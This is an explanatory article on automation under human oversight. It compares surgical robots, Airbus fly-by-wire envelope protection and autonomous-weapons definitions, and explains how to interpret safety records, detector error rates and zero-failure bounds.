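# Automation under human oversight in medicine, aviation and communications, and what changes when the decision is lethal

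## What automation, oversight and a safety record mean

In automation under human oversight, a machine does some or all of a task while a person approves its actions, watches it, or can stop it. One example is the automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall in airports and offices. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed. The device reads the heart's electrical rhythm and determines whether it matches a pattern that a shock can correct. If it does, some models wait for the bystander to press a button, while others deliver the shock automatically.

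A weapon can run through much the same sequence. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that can search for a target after launch. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. In both machines, "decides" means only that software picks one output over another, using a fixed rule or a trained model. The defibrillator fails if it lets a patient die whom a shock would have saved, while the munition fails, from its owner's standpoint, if the target survives or if it hits somebody else.

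### The machine's task and the person's position

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "formerly" makes this a little too narrow, because it excludes an insulin pump that corrects its dose every five minutes all night, which no nurse ever did but a nurse could in principle do. A more useful definition of automation is a machine doing a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do.

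A human is *in the loop* when the machine needs that person's approval for each action, as with the defibrillator that delivers a shock only when someone presses the button. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the person freezes, the machine still acts in the second case but not in the first.

People use these phrases inconsistently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to separate origins. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on weapons, to authorize consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide feedback that trains the model. Two people who both demand a human in the loop may therefore want different things.

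The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If the design also lets an operator step in and end an engagement, the weapon is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, and an operator can select a whole group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so one human decision may lead to several strikes. Just Security roughly matches semi-autonomous to "in the loop" and operator-supervised to "on the loop".

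The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a human in the loop, although many officials cite such a rule. These definitions date from January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned the change in a letter to the defense secretary a week later.

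The same drone could have a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on the operator's orders. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

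A person in either position may still achieve very little. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding form is handover, in which the person takes control when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person must notice a bad output and decide whether to override (cancel or replace) it. The most demanding form is what they call synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either would alone.

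All of this assumes a person who can recognize that something is wrong and has the means to change it. Overseers often fail to recognize problems. They may accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias), or check its output less closely because it has usually been right (complacency).

People can also oversee a system without reviewing each case. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report provides oversight in real time. A developer who tracks a system's accuracy over thousands of scans and retrains it when the accuracy drifts also provides oversight, as does a compliance officer who can order the retraining. Gaube and colleagues treat these as layers that a high-risk system often needs together.

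### Four stages

Engineers long described automation by a single level. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten steps, from a human who gets no help to a computer that acts without any human input. On one step near the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which puts the human in the loop. On the next, the computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, which puts the human on the loop.

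In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation separately at four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. An automated external defibrillator gathers information through its pads, analyses the rhythm, decides whether to give a shock, and acts by discharging. Models with a shock button differ from those without one only at the last stage.

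A single automation level doesn't show which part of a task is automated. For example, software might examine a head scan, mark suspect regions and give a probability of bleeding, while a doctor decides on treatment and carries it out. A surgical robot might move the instruments while the surgeon looks, interprets and decides. Both might score somewhere in the middle of the scale, yet the software automates analysis and the robot automates action. They fail differently (a missed bleed, a slipped instrument) and need different protection. The single scale also implies that more automation always means less human control, which is false of a robot arm that filters the tremor out of a surgeon's hand movements.

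The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator, ranks the selected targets, times the shot and homes in, provided that the operator decides which targets to select. Three of the four stages may therefore be almost wholly automatic. The operator still makes the decision, which is the third stage, but chooses among potential targets that the machine has found and identified.

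The four stages describe a machine better than they predict how its operator will behave. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic, David Kaber, that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems, where outcomes depend on more than how a person processes information.

### What a claim of safety needs

Suppose a manufacturer reports nine deaths among users of an automated pump. Readers can't interpret that number without knowing how thoroughly anyone looked for deaths. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, considers how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. Voluntary reports are a poor basis for estimating a rate because nobody knows what share of events they capture. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes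 that regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using them to assign frequencies.

The next part of a safety record is exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. If 2,000 patients wore the pump for three years each, the exposure is 6,000 patient-years, and nine deaths give a rate of 1.5 per 1,000 patient-years. The choice of unit matters. Much of the danger in flying is in take-off and landing, so a rate per hour makes long flights look safer than a rate per flight does.

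The rate then has to be compared with another, usually the rate for the same task done without the machine. Suppose similar patients without the pump die at 1 per 1,000 patient-years. Six deaths would have been expected anyway, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 15% of the time, so the nine observed are weak evidence against the pump. But *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating such a calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. Doubling them to eighteen brings the probability below one in ten thousand, so the conclusion can change with the reporting rate, which is unknown.

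*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* shows the same need for a comparator. The study planned to follow 1,250 patients to check whether an inhaled painkiller harms the liver. The researchers expected a few liver problems in such a group whatever the drug did, so they added a control group of similar size. For a machine under supervision, one comparator may not be enough, because the person alone, the machine alone and the two together can have three different failure rates. The supervisor may add errors as well as remove them.

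Even with a good comparison, analysts may credit the wrong cause. A hospital that buys new pumps often retrains its nurses in the same month, and an airline that buys aircraft with better automation also gets newer engines. Random assignment deals with this because the other changes then affect both groups alike. Nobody assigns airliners to airlines at random, so analysts use weaker methods, such as comparing operators who adopted the equipment at different times. Where they can't separate the causes, the good record belongs to the machine, training, maintenance and rules together, and it would be a mistake to expect the machine alone to produce the same record in a different setting.

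### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

Many automated systems depend on a yes-or-no judgement, and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed cases from false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases a detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. The table gives invented results for software that looks for bleeding in 1,000 head scans.

| | Software flags the scan | Software leaves it alone | Total |
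|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bleeding present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No bleeding | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, and specificity is 855/900, or 95%. Of the 135 flagged scans, 90 show bleeding, so two-thirds of the flags are correct.

That last figure depends on how common bleeding is. If the same software reads 10,000 scans of which only 100 show bleeding, it still finds 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. Only about 15% of its flags are now right, even though its detection and false-alarm rates have not changed. Anyone who moves a detector from a setting where true cases are common to one where they are rare should expect its alarms to be less reliable.

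Designers can usually trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the software flags a case. The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm, and data on accuracy cannot show that.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

It is easy to read too much into a record of zero failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended a rule that James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand had set out in 1983: after *n* trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

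If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For *n* = 300 the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact answer is 0.99%). A device that fails once in a hundred uses would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, so 300 such trials cannot rule out a failure rate close to 1%. In a hospital that uses the device 10,000 times a year, that rate would mean nearly a hundred failures annually. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

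The rule assumes that the trials resemble the later use and that somebody would have noticed any failure. Three hundred landings in calm weather put no bound on the failure rate in a crosswind. The bound is also deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare options. A machine with 300 trials and no failures has a bound of 1%, and one with 3,000 has a bound of 0.1%, but the two may be equally safe because the difference reflects only the amount of testing.

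### Death as failure and death as result

All of these methods need a definition of failure. In a hospital, an airliner or an emergency-call network, a death that the system causes or should have prevented is a failure. Engineers can still accept some risk. *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, quotes the US military's safety standard, which aims at "acceptable risk" within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. The same standard counts a death as a mishap only if it was unintentional, a qualifier that hardly matters for a pump or an autopilot.

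For weapons, the Department of Defense defines failure as a loss of intended functionality. It says that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

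Under those definitions, a death may be the intended result, a side effect within the permitted limits, or a failure. A death count can't show which it was without knowledge of who died, what the commander intended and what the law permitted. The two detector errors also change meaning, since a false alarm can be an attack on someone who was never a target and a miss leaves an enemy unharmed.

The directive provides for a safe default, a state that a system can fall back to without serious harm when it is unsure or has failed. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. Some automated weapons, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, do not aim at people, so a human death is normally a failure for them, much as it is for a defibrillator.

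## Surgical robots that carry out a surgeon's movements

A surgical robot such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci automates only the last of the four stages, the action. The surgeon sits at a console near the patient, views a magnified 3D picture from a camera inside the body, and moves two hand controllers. Robot arms at the bedside reproduce these movements with thin instruments inserted through small incisions. Surgeons carried out about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

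### From the hand to the instrument

Sensors in the joints of each hand controller measure the joint angles many times a second. Software uses those angles and the lengths of the controller's links to calculate the position and orientation of the surgeon's hand. It then passes on the change since the last reading rather than the absolute position, which makes a clutch possible. A surgeon whose hands have drifted to an awkward spot can disengage the controllers, bring the hands back and re-engage without moving the instruments inside the patient. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes recordings from Versius, another surgical robot, that include the clutch, the engagement state and the scaling alongside the hand positions.

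Scaling divides the surgeon's hand movement by a set factor. If the factor is 5, a 10 mm hand movement moves the instrument tip 2 mm. Symani, a robot for microsurgery, scales by up to 20, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025), which would reduce the same movement to half a millimetre. Scaling shrinks tremor in the same proportion, and a software filter removes more of it. A hand trembles roughly ten times a second, while deliberate movements are mostly much slower, so the filter can damp the fast changes and let the slow ones through.

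Smoothing a signal delays it. Yee and colleagues measured a bad case in a sensor they had built for hand-held instruments. Its depth reading lagged by about a third of a second, nearly all of it from smoothing, and a movement repeated once a second came out at 42% of its true size. A surgical robot has to use much lighter smoothing.

Finally, software converts the desired tip position into joint angles for the robot arm, and motors turn each joint until the measured angle matches. The instrument also has to pivot at the incision without dragging on it. This leaves a straight, rigid instrument four ways to move: tilting in two directions, rolling, and sliding in or out. Da Vinci instruments have a small wrist near the tip that restores the movements lost by pivoting at the incision.

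The robot reduces the surgeon's tremor but follows the surgeon's movements regardless of what the tissue is, so if the surgeon cuts the wrong duct, the robot does too. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts most commercial surgical robots at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. Surgeons also teleoperated the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), although those robots look far more independent than a da Vinci.

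### When the arms stop

The robot can override the surgeon by stopping. On the da Vinci 5, the instruments stop when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, and an emergency stop locks the arms. The system also reports an error when its built-in checks detect a fault. The team can clear some errors by restarting, but others end the robotic part of the operation.

A recent recall exposed a gap in these interlocks. According to the US Food and Drug Administration notice *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026), 47 consoles had viewer displays with outdated firmware. If one display failed, the surgeon lost depth perception, and if both failed, the surgeon saw nothing. The instruments still stayed live as long as the surgeon's head remained in the viewer, because the interlock uses the head's presence as a proxy for the surgeon's ability to see. Intuitive told hospitals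 that someone at the bedside should then use an external monitor to steer the instruments to a safe spot before restarting.

Freezing the instruments is a reasonable default because a motionless instrument usually does little harm, but it leaves the patient under anaesthetic with the operation unfinished. During a pig operation using the research console described in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms*, a software stall took up 3.7 minutes of a 32.5-minute robotic session. In a hospital, the safety of freezing depends on how well the team can finish the operation with hand-held instruments or open surgery.

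### The adverse-event reports

Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report suspected device-related harm to the FDA, and doctors and patients may do so. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used language-processing software to extract the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 events, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. US surgeons performed about 1.745 million robotic procedures over the same period.

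Broken or burnt pieces of instrument fell into the patient in 1,557 reports, which included 119 injuries and one death. Electrical arcing and damaged tip covers accounted for 1,111 reports and 193 injuries. A single category covers both instruments that moved without a command and instruments that did not work, and it had 1,078 reports, 52 injuries and two deaths. System errors and video problems made up 7% of reports but 59% of the cases in which surgeons stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way.

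Only five of the 144 death reports also described a malfunction, so the total is not a count of people killed by a robot. The researchers read the 86 death reports from before 2013 and found that reporters had attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery, while 27 gave no usable cause. Five is therefore not a reliable count of deaths caused by the robot either. Malfunctions were more common in the injury reports, appearing in 62% of the 410 that the team reviewed.

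*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers January 2015 to June 2025, when there were 66,651 reports and an estimated 15.9 million procedures. Per 100,000 procedures, that came to 420.1 reports, 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths. The earlier study's totals give about 609 reports, 80 injuries and 8.3 deaths per 100,000. The rate of reported deaths was therefore less than half the earlier one, but this may not mean that the actual death rate fell by that much.

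The data can't support that, partly because the procedure counts aren't comparable. Alemzadeh and colleagues used US procedures, and for 2004–2009 they estimated the numbers by measuring graphs in the manufacturer's investor presentations. Where sources disagreed, they took the larger figure, which lowers the rates. The later figure of 15.9 million is probably a worldwide total, since 3.15 million procedures were performed worldwide in 2025 alone. If most reports came from the United States, dividing them by worldwide use would make the robot look safer than it was.

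The counts of events are no more reliable. Manufacturers can report only the events they learn about, and hospitals that published their own figures had malfunctions in 3% of procedures on average, about six times the rate in MAUDE. Voluntary reporting is less of a problem than one might expect, because only 2% of the reports in the earlier study were voluntary. Reporting habits also change. The manufacturer changed its reporting practice in 2012, mostly for broken instrument cables, and publicity about robotic safety followed in 2013. Total reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 procedures in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while injuries and deaths together stayed near 83 per 100,000.

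Duplicate reports, by contrast, inflate the count. Alemzadeh and colleagues removed records that shared a database key, but that wouldn't catch separate reports of the same event from a hospital and a manufacturer.

The reported death rate also depends on the mix of operations. In 2007–2013 there were 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. A shift towards simpler operations would therefore lower the overall rate even if the machine stayed the same. Hsieh and Huang found that the single-incision da Vinci SP had 29.9 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi models. The SP may well carry more risk, but surgeons may also use it on different patients and report its problems more diligently.

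Neither study has a comparison group or counts all deaths after robotic surgery. In ROLARR, a randomized trial in rectal cancer, 0.9% of patients died within 30 days, or 900 per 100,000. Rectal cancer surgery is riskier than most, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between this rate and 3.1 per 100,000. MAUDE mostly captures deaths that someone linked to the device.

### Trials against hand-held instruments

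The ROLARR trial and a later trial, REAL, compared robotic surgery for rectal cancer with conventional laparoscopy, in which the surgeon holds long keyhole instruments by hand. Rectal cancer is a favourable test for the robot because the surgeon works deep in a narrow pelvis, where steady, jointed instruments ought to help.

The ROLARR trial assigned 471 patients at 29 sites in 10 countries to robotic or laparoscopic surgery. Surgeons had to convert to open surgery, the trial's main outcome, in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of laparoscopic ones, a difference that chance could explain (*P* = 0.16). *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?*, a review, reports similar complication rates in the two groups and no significant difference in bladder or sexual function at six months. The robotic operations cost about $1,100 more each.

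REAL was larger, and its results were more favourable to robotic surgery. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* reports that the trial randomized 1,240 patients at 11 Chinese centres and analysed 1,171. The main outcome was recurrence in or near the original site within three years. The latest results, from 2025, have a median follow-up of 43 months. The recurrence rate was 1.6% after robotic surgery and 4.0% after laparoscopy (hazard ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.22–0.92), or about one recurrence avoided for every 42 patients treated robotically. At three years, 87.2% of the robotic group were alive and free of disease, compared with 83.4% of the laparoscopic group. Overall survival was 94.7% with robotic surgery and 93.0% with laparoscopy, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* adds that urinary function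 was better in the robotic group throughout the first year.

The trials may have produced different results because REAL required surgeons to have completed their learning curve, while ROLARR's surgeons had varying robotic experience, though the trials also differed in patients, countries and main outcome. The wider evidence leans towards the robot but is not conclusive. *Robotic versus laparoscopic TME for rectal cancer* pooled 23 studies, not all of them randomized, with 6,360 patients in total, and estimated the odds of local recurrence after robotic surgery at 0.75 times those after laparoscopy (interval 0.54 to 1.05).

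So there is decent evidence that the robot helps practised surgeons with one difficult operation. But trials of this size provide little information about rare machine failures. Even if no malfunction had killed any of the 586 patients who had robotic surgery in REAL, the 3/*n* rule would only put the rate of such deaths below about 1 in 200.

### Robots that choose the next movement

In all of those operations a surgeon chose every movement. Researchers have been handing some of those choices to software, at first with a lot of engineering around each task. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021) described a robot called STAR that sewed together the ends of intestine in living pigs. STAR generated several stitching plans, the operator picked one, and the robot carried it out.

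*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot system that learned from recorded demonstrations. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and other institutions tested it on eight gallbladders from dead pigs. The task was the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon clips the duct and artery and cuts between the clips. The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight organs with no human correction.

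*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes SRT-H as having two levels. Every three seconds, a planner processes the five latest camera frames and produces the next task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also flags whether something has gone wrong and, if so, produces a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right. A second model turns whichever instruction applies into about two seconds of motion. For training, the researchers put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to recover.

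The robot needed that training, because it corrected itself six times per procedure on average, or about once every three steps, according to ZME Science. In one case on the project's page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reached for both tubes at once before a corrective instruction redirected it to one. The planner chose the right next task 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. Recovery therefore probably depended on having several chances to fix a mistake, and there might be fewer chances if an artery were bleeding.

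People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, and the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also very few, so the upper bound on the failure rate is still 31% by the exact formula behind the 3/*n* rule.

Tests on living animals came next. In December 2025 the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot had its Toumai robot operate on the bile duct of a live pig. Firstpost reports that the robot got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt and corrected the rest. The report relies on the company's own description of an operation on one animal.

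Yee and colleagues gave much more detail in September 2026. They trained a system on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits with hand-held instruments, then let it operate on four other rabbits. It completed three of the operations, each in a single run of 15 to 34 seconds that ended with an electrically heated cut. In the fourth, a controller that keeps the arm's joints within their limits aborted when the surgeon handed over to the software, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

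The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The robot could move well enough to remove an appendix, but it relied on the surgeon to indicate the phase of the operation by keypress. Software was supposed to identify the phase, but its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time.

In simulation, the researchers also let progressively more of the vision model adapt during training. The system's predictions moved closer to the surgeon's recorded movements, which is usually a sign of improvement, but the share of runs that put dangerous strain on the incision point rose from 6% to 69%. This result should worry anyone who approves such systems on accuracy scores.

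Work on patients has been more cautious. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes Horizon Surgical's first human trial of a cataract robot. AI identifies the tissues inside the eye from live images and guides the robot's movements, but a surgeon still operates it. The version in that trial had two arms, one of which held the eye still.

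## Flight controls that limit or override the pilot

In an airliner with fly-by-wire controls, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A surgical robot also converts hand movements into machine movements, but it reproduces what the surgeon does, while fly-by-wire software can limit the plane's response. Even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the plane responds only as much as the software allows. Airbus introduced such limits to ordinary airliners with the A320 in 1988.

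In normal flight, an A320 pilot uses the stick to request a movement of the aircraft, and computers set the angles of the control surfaces to produce it. Pulling the stick back requests a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which people on board feel as multiples of normal gravity (g). Moving it sideways requests a rate of roll, up to 15° per second. If the pilot lets go, the computers hold the flight path and correct for gusts and changes of thrust. Since software already translates every request, it can apply a limit as one more step in the calculation.

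### The limits on an A320

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft stays controllable and intact. Envelope protection is the software that keeps the aircraft within those limits.

The most important limit applies to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from it and lift drops sharply. Pilots can cause a stall by pulling back when they feel the aircraft sink. On the A320, once the angle passes a first threshold, alpha prot, the stick controls the angle of attack instead of the load factor. Releasing the stick returns the wing to alpha prot, and pulling it fully back raises the angle to alpha max, just short of the stall. Between alpha prot and alpha max, a function called alpha floor can automatically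 apply full take-off thrust.

The A320's flight controls keep the load factor between +2.5 g and −1 g when the flaps and slats are retracted, and between +2 g and 0 when they are out. The bank limit follows from the 2.5 g limit. In a level turn the vertical part of the lift has to equal the weight, so the load factor at a bank angle φ is 1/cos φ, which reaches 2.5 at about 66°. The aircraft stops rolling at 67°. If the pilot releases the stick at a bank steeper than 33°, the aircraft rolls back to 33°.

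The software raises the nose when the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed. *Airbus Control Laws* (Albright, 2015) quotes the manual for the larger A330 and A340, on which the software adds a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g. If the pilot keeps pushing the stick forward, its nose-down effect gradually falls to zero at about 16 knots above the limit.

*Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the protection worked on an A321, a stretched A320, near Paris in July 2012. The pilot flying had pulled the thrust levers to idle, which disconnected the automatic thrust but left the autopilot on. At 4,000 feet the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude, and the speed fell for half a minute while both pilots looked outside for another aircraft. The autopilot then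 disconnected at 177 knots, 26 knots below the lowest speed the crew could have selected. The pilot added thrust but also pulled back for about ten seconds, the wrong response so close to a stall. The protection capped the angle of attack, and the aircraft sank only 160 feet before it recovered.

The pilot never recognized that the protection had activated. It activates without a specific sound, and the BEA concluded that training had not prepared crews well enough to identify it.

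### When the sensors fail

An A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and the computers discard one whose reading differs too much from the average. According to Airbus (2023), the protections keep working after any single failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The flight controls then switch from "normal law" to "alternate law" or "direct law".

| | Normal law | Alternate law, reduced protections | Direct law |
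|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Firm maximum | Gentle nose-down tendency and stall warning | Stall warning |
| Load factor | +2.5 g to −1 g | Similar limits | No limit |
| Pitch | 30° up, 15° down | No limit | No limit |
| Bank | 67° | No limit | No limit |

Pilots can therefore lose the stall protection they are used to, usually just as something else has gone wrong. This happened on Air France 447 in 2009, after ice blocked its speed sensors, and on AirAsia 8501, an A320, in December 2014. Aviation Today (2015) reports that the AirAsia aircraft's rudder system had malfunctioned 23 times in the year before the crash. After the fourth alert of the flight, the crew's actions cut power to the computers that managed the rudder system. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law. AINonline's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) quotes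 the Indonesian investigators, who blamed later crew actions "leading to inability to control the aircraft in the Alternate Law". The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people aboard.

The result can be worse if the protections stay on and use false readings. BFU (2015), an interim report by German investigators, describes an A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people aboard. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5°, which was harmless at the time. But the angle that triggers the protection, called alpha prot, falls as an aircraft flies faster, and near 31,000 feet it had dropped to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but the descent still reached 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over,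 pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, by which time the computers had discarded the only sensor still working.

The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back for most of the next hour. The crew had no procedure for this in their handbook, so they exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who suggested turning off an air data unit, one of the three boxes that process the sensor readings. This put the aircraft into alternate law, and the nose stopped dropping. A month later Airbus told operators to turn off two of the three units in such a case, and warned that even holding the stick fully back might not stop the descent.

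Frozen sensors can also keep the protection from activating when the aircraft needs it, which is a miss rather than a false alarm like the 2014 case. In November 2008 an A320 of XL Airways Germany was on a test flight from Perpignan in southern France. Water from a rinse three days earlier had frozen in two of the aircraft's sensors, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The pilots slowed down to check the low-speed protection, but the stuck sensors kept indicating a modest angle and it never activated. Albright (2016) notes that the crew had no formal training or set procedure for such a test, and they stalled too low to recover.

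### Limits that a pilot can push through

Boeing chose differently for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, distinguishes limiting the pilot from deterring the pilot. If a 777 pilot rolls past the set bank angle, a motor makes the control wheel much harder to turn, but the pilot can keep rolling by applying more force. The pilot can also use a guarded switch to disconnect the computers entirely.

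*Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes the dispute between the two schools. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted a button that would allow an extra half g per press, up to 3.5 g. Designers build in a 50% margin above 2.5 g, and Rogers argued that overstressing an aircraft is better than hitting a mountain. Supporters of this view cited a China Airlines 747 that fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g to recover, tearing off parts of the tail, and then landed in San Francisco.

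John Lauber of Airbus replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and so would never have entered the dive. An extra half g could also turn a near-stall into a stall, and nobody had the data to design training for such a button. Hard limits also help near the ground, because a pilot can pull fully back at once without fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft. According to the manual that Albright quotes, airline pilots rarely feel high g and tend to pull hesitantly at first and then too hard.

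The dispute depends partly on whether emergencies in which exceeding the limit would save the aircraft are more common than those in which a startled pilot pulls too far. Lauber probably had the better argument on that point. But both sides mostly assumed that the limit would be in the right place, and on the A321 in 2014 it wasn't. Airbus's remedy amounts to an override, although the pilot has to diagnose the problem and use two switches, whereas a 777 pilot could just push harder. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new designs, accepts either hard or soft limits.

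### Accident rates by generation

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which covers 1958 to 2025, sorts Western-built jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and better navigation, and the fourth has fly-by-wire with envelope protection. In 2025, the ten-year average rate of fatal accidents was 0.14 per million flights for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth. Airbus's definition of a fatal accident includes serious injuries. Airbus also reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in the fourth generation.

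Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in overall rates. Airbus's traffic shares imply very roughly 140 million third-generation and 160 million fourth-generation flights over the ten years, so the rates correspond to about 19 and 6 accidents respectively. If the two generations were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

It is harder to establish whether envelope protection caused the difference. The 91% compares averages over each generation's whole history, so the third-generation figure includes the 1980s, when flying was more dangerous for everyone. The ten-year rates avoid this problem, but in both comparisons the airlines with the newest jets may also have better training, stricter regulators and easier routes, and the jets carry other new equipment. Airbus, whose aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, has an interest in the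 answer, though it also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

Airbus counts a crash as loss of control only if a system failure was not the primary cause, so the 91% figure may exclude crashes caused by the flight controls. The fourth generation also includes the 777 and 787, so the figures can't settle the argument between Rogers and Lauber.

Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, fell by 60% between the same two generations, which is less than the fall in the kind of accident that envelope protection targets. Better airlines and training should reduce both kinds of accident, so the difference is still some evidence that envelope protection helped, though how much is unclear. A much better test would compare A320s and older-style 737s at the same airlines, on the same routes and in the same years.

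The 0.04 figure also excludes the deadliest crash of 2025. In June, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Airbus excluded it because investigators had not yet classified the cause. *One year of Air India tragedy* (The Week, 2026) reports their preliminary finding that the fuel switches moved to the cutoff position, which starved the engines. By July 2026 they had found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism (Xinhua, *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch*, 2026). The final report was still not public at a Supreme Court hearing on November 18 (Mohanty, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, 2026). The government's lawyer said it might be ready in two or three weeks (Hindustan Times, *Air India crash probe at 'fag end', Centre tells Supreme Court*, 2026).

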